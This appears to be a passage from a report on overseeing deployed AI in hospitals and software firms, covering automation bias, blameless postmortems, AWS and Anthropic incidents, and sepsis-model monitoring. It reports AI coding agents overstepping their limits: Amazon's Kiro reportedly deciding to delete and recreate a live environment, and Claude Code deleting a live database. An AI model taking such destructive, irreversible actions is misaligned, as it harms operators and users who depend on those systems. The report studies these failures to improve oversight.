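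Everett and colleagues also found that when the doctor went first, the AI's second opinion often partly repeated the doctor's, because the AI received the doctor's answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organization that wants two independent judgments has to hide each from the other until both are complete.

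People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, before and after seeing an AI answer with its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where at least one source seemed to support the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 cases where none did.

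The doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so this comparison was not randomized. Questions with convincing but misleading sources may simply be harder. Still, the doctors had committed to an answer and looked at the sources, and most abandoned that answer when the sources looked convincing.

### Written reasons and warnings

Requiring reviewers to give written reasons for their decisions takes fewer resources, but there is less evidence that it works. If a hospital asks for a reason only when staff reject the AI's advice, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing, which may increase automation bias. The hospital could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the AI.

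The wording of the question probably matters too. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were nearly as confident after missing a defect as after catching one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Asking "Are you confident?" on a review form would therefore reveal little. Asking which requirement the reviewer tested, and what happened, at least makes it harder to approve the work without testing anything, though busy reviewers may still paste in the same answer each time or have an AI system write it.

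According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations written by the AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For example, a reviewer can easily check a dose when the explanation points to the line in the patient's chart where it appears, but a fluent paragraph about why a diagnosis fits may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

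Better evidence supports warnings that point to the doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each case. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

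The doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light can also mark a wrong answer green if the three models share a blind spot with ChatGPT, and doctors who have learned to focus on red answers may barely look at it. Reviewers should still check some green cases at random, and a hospital could plant a few errors among them to see whether reviewers catch them.

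### Rotation and workload

Rotating reviewers has less support than one might expect. In the flight simulator experiment, complacency set in after about 20 minutes, which suggests that review shifts should be short. But the experiment did not test whether a break or a new reviewer restores attention. Frequent rotation also gives each reviewer less time to learn what a model's normal output looks like and which mistakes it tends to make.

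Better evidence supports giving reviewers time only for reviewing, since the people in the simulator noticed failures well when monitoring was their only task. A hospital could set aside half an hour for checking outlines instead of fitting it in between appointments. It could also limit how many outputs one person reviews in that time, though that gets harder as AI output grows.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people followed bad advice at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate when they were rushed. In Dissanayake's experiment, the programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so this does not prove that more time leads to more catches. But they also went without typing for 62% of the time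 on tasks where they caught the defect, against 43% on the others, which fits with stopping to read and think. A manager who measures reviewers by how busy they look could discourage these pauses.

Managers cannot yet rely on sensors to detect when a reviewer needs a break. Among programmers who wore smartwatches, neither heart nor breathing measurements differed reliably between the defects they caught and those they missed. Eye tracking was not dependable either. Planted errors measure lapses in attention more directly. A hospital could spread them across the shift, compare the miss rates for the first and last hours, and shorten review sessions if the last hour is clearly worse.

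## Investigating AI failures without settling on one cause

Reluctance to simplify means continuing to investigate after finding an easy explanation. When an AI error gets past a reviewer and hurts someone, the reviewer may have been careless, but investigators who stop there may never ask how many outputs the reviewer had to check that day or whether colleagues would have missed the same error. Investigators who continue list the explanations that fit the facts and look for evidence that would be likely if one were true and unlikely if another were. They also record the conditions that made the error likely, even if someone clearly made a mistake.

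An ambient scribe might write 50 milligrams when the doctor said 15. The software may have confused "fifteen" with "fifty," which sound alike, or a recent update may have made it less accurate with numbers. The doctor may have signed without reading the dose, or read it and trusted the software. If the hospital kept the recording, staff can run it through the old and new versions several times each. If only the new version writes 50, the update probably contributed to the error. If the log shows that the doctor had the note open for four seconds, the doctor probably did not read it.

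Both findings can be true, and the patient would have been safe if either had been different. The hospital could ask the vendor to fix the update and also show each drafted dose beside the one in the patient's chart. An investigation that stopped at the four seconds would have led only to a reminder to read notes carefully, and the software would have kept making the same mistake for other doctors.

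### How a blameless postmortem works

Software teams routinely write a postmortem after an incident. It usually contains a timeline, the harm done, the conditions that contributed, how staff noticed the problem, and a list of changes with a person responsible for each. In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume their colleagues acted sensibly given what they knew at the time, and ask why the mistaken action seemed reasonable to them.

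Suppose an engineer deletes a live database, believing it to be a test copy. In the postmortem, investigators still record who did what, but they also ask why the two databases had similar names, why the engineer's account could delete either one, and why the command ran without confirmation. "Be more careful" is a poor proposal for change because nobody can check whether it has happened.

The main argument for leaving blame out of a postmortem is that the engineer who typed the command knows more than anyone about why it seemed reasonable, and will say less if they could be fired for it. Leaving out blame doesn't excuse sabotage or hiding a mistake, and managers remain responsible for making the changes. Avoiding blame can also make a postmortem vague. Finding that the process failed is no more useful than blaming the engineer unless someone then has to repair the process.

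Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published good examples. In October 2025, an outage of about 14.5 hours began with two automated programs that kept a database service's network addresses up to date. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), AWS attributes the outage to the timing of the programs' actions and blames no one. One program was running unusually late. The other installed the newest list of addresses and started deleting very old lists. At that moment the late program put an old list back into use, and the other program deleted it, which left the service with no addresses.

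### The interrupted cost tool

Amazon responded differently when the press linked an outage to its own AI. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran. Employees also told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption involving AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

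Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

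The two sides also disagree about where in Amazon the second incident happened, though it apparently did occur. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged the incident but said it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

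In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment in December, and the newspaper had already printed the company's explanation about access. Amazon and the newspaper can both be right about what happened and still disagree about which part of it to call the cause.

"User error" explains why the deletion was possible. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, whatever it decided. Narrowing permissions is therefore a good fix, since it protects against confusion by either the agent or an engineer. But "user error" does not explain why Kiro chose to delete a working system, how the employee got such broad permissions, or why nobody else had to approve the change.

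Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action, but an investigator also needs to know how likely it was in each case. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but might have done so far less often than Kiro. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the AI's output had not received the approval that human work usually would. If so, the usual approval process might have stopped an engineer from deleting the environment by hand.

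An investigator could test several explanations separately:

| Possible condition | Evidence that would support it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro tends to choose drastic repairs | Given the same task many times on a copy, it deletes the environment far more often than engineers do | The agent, or the jobs it may do |
| Permissions were too broad | Other employees had access they did not need | Access rules |
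| AI changes skipped a check | Similar changes made by hand had needed a second person | Approval rules |
| Staff felt pressed to use the agent | Engineers say they would otherwise have done the job by hand | Targets for AI use |

The last row reflects Engadget's report that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and were tracking adoption closely. No public evidence shows that the goal influenced the engineers in December, but the possibility is worth checking. Investigators who settle on "user error" as the cause would have no reason to check it.

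Amazon blamed the user, but it also added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It said that it reviews every incident, however small the effect on customers, through a process called Correction of Error. Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that Amazon posted an internal postmortem, which may cover everything in the table. It would be unfair to judge Amazon's engineers by the press statement, which was written to correct a newspaper rather than as a postmortem.

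Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, thinks the statement did harm anyway. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Quinn complains that AWS usually owns its failures, and does it well, but defends itself when someone mentions AI. Quinn writes to entertain and admits to not having used Kiro at scale, so the piece is weak evidence about the tool. Its point about engineers is stronger. They also read the company's public statements, and an engineer who expects to be named as the cause has a reason to leave something out of the next internal review.

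People can also give a fuller account of their own mistakes than "user error". Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which system was real. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He explained that by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes, he had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. Another engineer can act on that explanation by restoring those checks.

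### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 a series of outages hit Amazon's shopping site. The two largest in press reports had different causes. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that on March 2 customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon's AI assistant Q partly triggered that incident, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On March 5 the site lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

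On March 10 Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (wide damage from a single fault). The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI without established safeguards among the contributing factors. The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, had written that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes.

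Amazon disputed much of this. It said only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI and said the meeting was a regular weekly one.

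Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the document's reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared before the meeting. The deletion alone does not show why, and there are at least two possible explanations. Someone may have removed an embarrassing finding, or may have checked the incidents and found that the first draft was wrong. The document's editing history and the records of each incident would help determine which is correct.

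The sign-off dispute may partly be about scope. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary program covering about 335 of the most critical retail systems. Engineers needed extra approvals and documentation before releasing changes to these systems, and NDTV reports that two people had to review each change. These rules applied to critical changes whether or not AI had helped make them. Amazon could therefore have tightened approvals without adding a rule about AI.

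That doesn't fully reconcile the accounts, because the Financial Times said Treadwell's note contained a rule specifically about AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune no such requirement existed. Perhaps Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it, or the newspaper misread the note. The full note would help clarify this, as would the settings of Amazon's approval software after the meeting, which would show whether it blocked junior engineers' AI-assisted changes to less critical systems.

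Amazon's phrase "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept for an incident in which an AI tool gave the bad advice. The company may mean that the wiki was the real problem, since an engineer who read the old page could have made the same mistake. But that engineer might have noticed the page's date or a mention of a retired system, which an AI answer can leave out. Amazon could test this by giving some engineers the page and others the tool's answer, and counting how many in each group spot the problem. If the engineers given the tool's answer do worse, the tool should show the age of its sources.

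Those who blamed AI were also simplifying. If the reported figures are right, the outage partly triggered by Q accounted for

$$\frac{120{,}000}{120{,}000 + 6{,}300{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

of the orders lost in the two outages. The reported cause of the rest was a change that bypassed the approval process. A company that responded only by restricting AI would have left the larger problem alone.

Counting the incidents that "involved AI" settles little, because AI will be involved in many incidents by chance once most engineers use it. The useful comparison is between rates:

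$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{AI-assisted incidents} / \text{AI-assisted changes}}{\text{other incidents} / \text{other changes}}$$

Amazon has not published how many changes were made with and without AI. Suppose AI assisted half of them, and that the meeting covered the four high-severity incidents that Roytburg reports for one week. If AI-assisted changes were no riskier than others, the chance that at most one of the four incidents would involve AI is 31%. If they were twice as risky, the chance is 11%. One incident in four is slightly reassuring, but it is too little evidence to tell whether AI-assisted changes were twice as risky or no riskier.

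The job cuts are another possible factor. Several engineers told the Financial Times that layoffs had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. A first test would be to compare teams that lost staff with similar teams that did not, though managers may have cut teams that were already struggling. Layoffs and AI could also combine to cause incidents if the remaining engineers use AI to keep up and have less time to check its output.

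Amazon has since changed what it asks of its engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) announced a revised guideline in October under which the outcome matters most, not the tools used. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the guideline emphasizes results for customers over how much engineers use AI. Whatever the reason for the change, it should make it easier for an engineer to decide that an agent is wrong for a particular job.

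### Anthropic's overlapping bugs

Some failures have several causes. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers, and their complaints contradicted each other. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made this misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

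A second bug, from August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a change to the way Claude picks its next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to calculations done at mismatched levels of precision, fixed that, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, that the workaround had been hiding.

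The engineers had found a real cause and reasonably assumed it was the only one. Testing the new code without the workaround could have proved them wrong, but only under the right conditions. The fault appeared or vanished depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on.

Overlapping bugs can also make a correct repair look like a failure. If a team fixes one of three bugs and complaints continue, it may conclude that it fixed the wrong thing and undo the repair. If complaints fall by half, it may stop looking for the other two bugs. It helps to write down beforehand which symptoms a repair should remove, and on which machines. For example, fixing the second bug should stop the stray Thai characters, but requests will still go to the wrong servers.

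Anthropic also explains why its checks missed the bugs. Its tests did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not at first connect them with that day's server change, which seemed routine. These explanations are more useful than the list of bugs, because a future bug will probably be different but could get past the same weak tests.

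The engineers could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there anyway. If a change is easy to reverse, this is a sensible way to protect users from a possible cause while keeping other explanations open.

A good postmortem did not prevent a similar episode. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more harmful changes in March and April 2026, this time mostly in the coding product built around the models. The first two overlapped, and the third came days after engineers had undone both. One change introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, who took more than a week to confirm the cause. Another change, an instruction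 to write shorter answers, passed weeks of testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic made the remaining change deliberately, lowering the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It accepted slightly less capable answers as a result and told users so in the product, then reversed the decision after complaints. Users who suspected that someone had chosen to weaken the product were partly right, though Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. According to Fortune (2026), the company rejected suggestions that it had not been open and said it had fully documented the causes.

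Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, since the company investigated itself and chose what to publish. Its failure was also easier to disclose than Amazon's, because a server bug is less embarrassing than a commercial coding agent that deletes a live system. Even so, other companies can learn more from Anthropic's account than from Amazon's public statements, because they could use it to look for the same gaps in their own tests.

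### The moral crumple zone in hospitals

Blaming the user is especially tempting in a hospital, where a named doctor approves most decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where blame fell on operators who had misleading instruments.

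The law tends to place responsibility on the doctor who used the tool. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a US surgical society, found few legal precedents on surgical AI. But courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. Judges have noted that a doctor must independently verify critical information. Surgeons generally accept that they have final responsibility.

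If a patient does badly, having rejected an AI's recommendation to depart from standard care may not protect the doctor from blame either, according to a survey of the public cited by Hashimoto and colleagues. Vendors can also use disclaimers and indemnity clauses in their contracts to shift legal risk to the hospital, which gives the hospital its own reason to prefer an explanation that attributes the failure to the surgeon.

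When an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury, the developer can also be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn about known limits, and the hospital for choosing the tool badly or failing to monitor it. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a bile duct injury that results from a combination of five failures: two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. A court or hospital investigator who considered only the surgeon would miss four of them.

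It is sometimes fair to blame the doctor, as when a surgeon ignores an obvious contradiction between the screen and the patient. But doctors can't be expected to check what they have no means or time to check. A surgeon usually cannot inspect a model's training data, and may have only seconds to decide whether a highlighted structure is the right one. Training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from bad advice. If most doctors would make the same mistake under the same conditions, replacing one of them will not prevent the next accident.

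Before a hospital blames a surgeon for accepting a wrong AI suggestion, it can test whether other surgeons would accept it too. It could put the same image and suggestion among the routine cases of 20 other surgeons in a simulator. If one of them accepts the suggestion, the hospital should look more closely at the original surgeon's judgment. If 12 do, it should first examine the display, the training and the decision to buy the tool. The surgeons must not know that the case is a test, because people who expect an error look harder for one.

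The hospital also needs the vendor's help, since only the vendor may know what changed in the last update or whether other customers have reported the same mistake. Even if a contract shifts liability to the hospital, it can still require the vendor to hand over version histories and similar complaints from other customers after a serious incident. Without that information, investigators will know far more about what the surgeon did than about what the software did, which will make the surgeon the easiest cause to find.

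## Watching how deployed AI performs from day to day

Investigators can tell whether an update contributed to an accident only if someone was already recording how the tool performed. In a hospital that uses AI, keeping that record is a large part of sensitivity to operations. Staff first test the tool on the hospital's own past patients, then run it silently, which means it scores current patients but clinicians don't see the scores. If the results are good enough, the hospital launches the tool and tracks a few measures it chose in advance. A named person investigates when a measure crosses a set limit, and staff test the tool again after a major update.

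A test on old records can show that a model built elsewhere performs poorly on the hospital's patients. The silent run shows what happens when a blood result arrives two hours late, which old records can't show because the late results have already been filled in. Only tracking after launch can show how doctors respond to the tool and whether its accuracy lasts. Staff error reports cannot replace any of these checks, because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

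### Counting the misses as well as the false alarms

Hospitals have learned much about monitoring deployed AI from tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. These tools give each patient a risk score and alert staff when it passes a threshold. A tool's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, and its positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

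The table shows 10,000 made-up hospital visits. The rates are close to those found at the University of Michigan in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 240 | 1,632 | 1,872 |
| No alert | 160 | 7,968 | 8,128 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{240}{400} = 60\%, \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{240}{1{,}872} \approx 13\%$$

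About seven in eight alerts are false, even though the tool correctly gives no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis. This is because few of the patients it scores have sepsis, a problem similar to the one with the South Wales police cameras. A lower threshold would catch some of the 160 missed patients but would cause more false alarms.

Hospital staff can estimate the positive predictive value by following up the alerts. This won't reveal the missed patients, who are harder to find because they make up only about one in 50 of the patients without an alert.

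### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the test's results as an AUC of 0.63 (where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect), a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts on 18% of hospitalizations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

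The model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help. When a later study, also described by Dutta and colleagues, counted only the predictions made before treatment began, the original model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each health system can adjust using its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, and the second version performed better at all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

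The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Hospitals therefore need to test even a good model locally.

The 60% also leaves some patients out. The new version does not give reliable scores in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the model's sensitivity there to about

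$$0.60 \times 0.70 = 42\%.$$

Nurses also get more false alarms than one would expect from these percentages. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts but counts only once in the 13% to 26%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* warns that counting patients this way can make the tool look more useful than it is. Wong and colleagues counted individual predictions instead and found that staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced that number considerably, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

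Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, ran the new version of the sepsis model without sending alerts before deciding whether to use it. Staff trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, then used it to score 198,494 new ones across nine hospitals from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It would have flagged about one visit in five.

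The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. The same visits included 5,832 cases by one standard definition, 3,881 by another and 2,366 by a third. The positive predictive value was 11.4% by the definition used in training and 5.9% and 6.8% by the other two. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before launch and keep to it. Otherwise, a change to the database query that identifies cases could halve the model's measured accuracy.

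### When a correct alert looks false

After launch, an AI tool's alert can change the outcome that staff use to judge whether the alert was right. Say a nurse gets a sepsis alert, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record shows an alert and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments "confounding medical interventions."

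The effect can be large. Imagine that 300 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and that a tool flags 1,000 patients, including 200 of the 300. Early treatment then prevents sepsis in 80 of those 200. The hospital records 120 cases among the flagged patients and 100 among the others:

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 200/1,000 = 20% | 120/1,000 = 12% |
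| Sensitivity | 200/300 ≈ 67% | 120/220 ≈ 55% |

Both measures have fallen because the tool worked. A manager who saw only the right-hand column might switch it off.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In Wong's study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if their organs were failing and doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm counts as a correct one.

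This could have distorted the comparison of Epic's two versions, because the new version was sending alerts while the original ran silently. Wong and colleagues answer that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the original before then. The silent run in Boston is more reassuring because nobody treating those patients saw the scores. With the model set to catch 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 20%, within the range at the four other health systems.

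A model can stay accurate while it harms patients. Suppose it predicts who will do badly after a demanding treatment, and doctors stop offering the treatment to people with high scores. More of them die, which matches the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that this can happen. It also shows that if a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes equally well before and after launch, the model is not useful for deciding on treatment, because a useful model would have led doctors to change some of those outcomes.

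Hospitals therefore need to track what happens to patients as well as the model's accuracy. For sepsis, they could record how soon patients receive antibiotics and how many die. A hospital study cited by Dutta and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after staff began receiving alerts from Epic's original model. But it compared patients before and after the launch, and staff may have become more watchful and diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Withholding a random share of alerts would give a fairer comparison, but this is hard to justify once staff depend on the tool. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of the model silently for that reason.

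### Telling drift from chance

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes of drift, including new medical devices, new billing codes, and changes in how common a disease is or in the systems that supply the data. COVID-19 changed several of these at once, and models built before the pandemic behaved unpredictably. A 2023 review, *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, found that most studies of sepsis tools after launch did not report how accurate the tools were in use. Of the three that did, two reported marked declines in accuracy.

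Performance measures can vary by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. Whether that variation suggests drift or chance depends largely on how many patients each period included.

A hospital can work out in advance how much variation to expect. Suppose its sepsis tool raises 100 alerts a week and 20% are correct. The normal week-to-week range is about

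$$20\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 20\% \pm 8 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A week at 13% is therefore no cause for concern by itself. If the hospital combines four weeks, the range narrows to about 4 points either way, and it could investigate whenever the four-week figure falls below 16%. If the true rate dropped to 12%, this rule would almost certainly detect the change within the first full four weeks. If it dropped only to 17%, the rule would detect it about 30% of the time. The rule would also produce a false alarm in about one year in four. The hospital has to choose a limit that triggers no more warnings than its staff have time to act on, because people learn to ignore drift warnings that are usually wrong, as they do with bedside alarms.

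Dutta and colleagues tracked the new Epic model's accuracy weekly during the silent run and found no drift. But the run lasted only five and a half months, which was too short to include a winter flu season, and the model did not change during that time.

Some changes should prompt a new test even if monitoring has not yet shown a problem. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists new software versions, new devices, altered data feeds, different patients and redesigned workflows. It recommends that a hospital keep its own log of versions, agree on monitoring limits before launch, and name one clinician as the tool's owner alongside an oversight committee. Without a named owner, a warning that a limit has been crossed can sit in a shared mailbox for weeks.

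AI-drafted notes need a different method because no blood test or later diagnosis shows whether a note was right. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that doctors write a short version of one note in 20 before reading the draft, or about one a day for a doctor with 20 daily appointments. Comparing the two can reveal omissions that are easy to miss in a fluent draft, such as a patient's own account of why they feel ill. The paper also recommends checking the conversations where omissions matter most, such as those about a serious diagnosis.

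There is little evidence on which monitoring methods work best. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, called the research sparse and varied. In 2026, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, still found little evidence from systems in routine use.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

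The best figures come from a national survey of US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals in 2024 used predictive AI built into their health records. The survey asked those hospitals how many of their models they had checked:

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
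|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same survey, explains that the questions were about checks on a hospital's own data. This is encouraging, and the share of hospitals that checked all or most models had risen since 2023, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. But the survey does not show how good the checks were. A hospital could answer yes whether it checked its sepsis alerts once after launch or every week.

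Another 18% of the hospitals did not know whether they monitored their models after launch, which leaves only about 3% that said they monitored none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. If that person does not know, a clinical department may be monitoring the models, or nobody may be.

Three-quarters of hospitals said several groups were accountable for evaluating AI, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Several groups can catch more problems than one, but each may assume that another is watching. This happened in Leveson's case with the drug that the nurse did not give before surgery. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally. They probably have fewer people who could do it, and their patients may be quite unlike those in the vendor's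 training data.

These figures cover only predictive AI, and hospitals have since widely adopted generative AI, which writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that 73% used it to draft notes from appointments. The paper gives no figures on testing or monitoring, so it is unclear whether these checks have kept up with adoption.

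Hospitals cannot count on developers to plan for monitoring AI after launch. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study that found that only about 9% of the health care AI models the US Food and Drug Administration had approved came with such a plan. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. At launch, the work on data protection and purchasing was more complete than the local tests or the rules for when to stop using the tool.

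### What the nurses know

Doctors and nurses often have no formal part in monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarizes a review of 12 studies of AI in patient care. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil does not name the review, which makes the finding hard to check. The title also overstates the evidence, since a hospital may have clinician oversight that a published study doesn't mention.

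The finding is still plausible and does not contradict the survey. Technical staff can watch a model's accuracy on a dashboard while nurses have no way to tell them that the alerts arrive during shift change. Evans (2026) found a similar gap in published frameworks for developing and evaluating such tools. None of the frameworks suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch.

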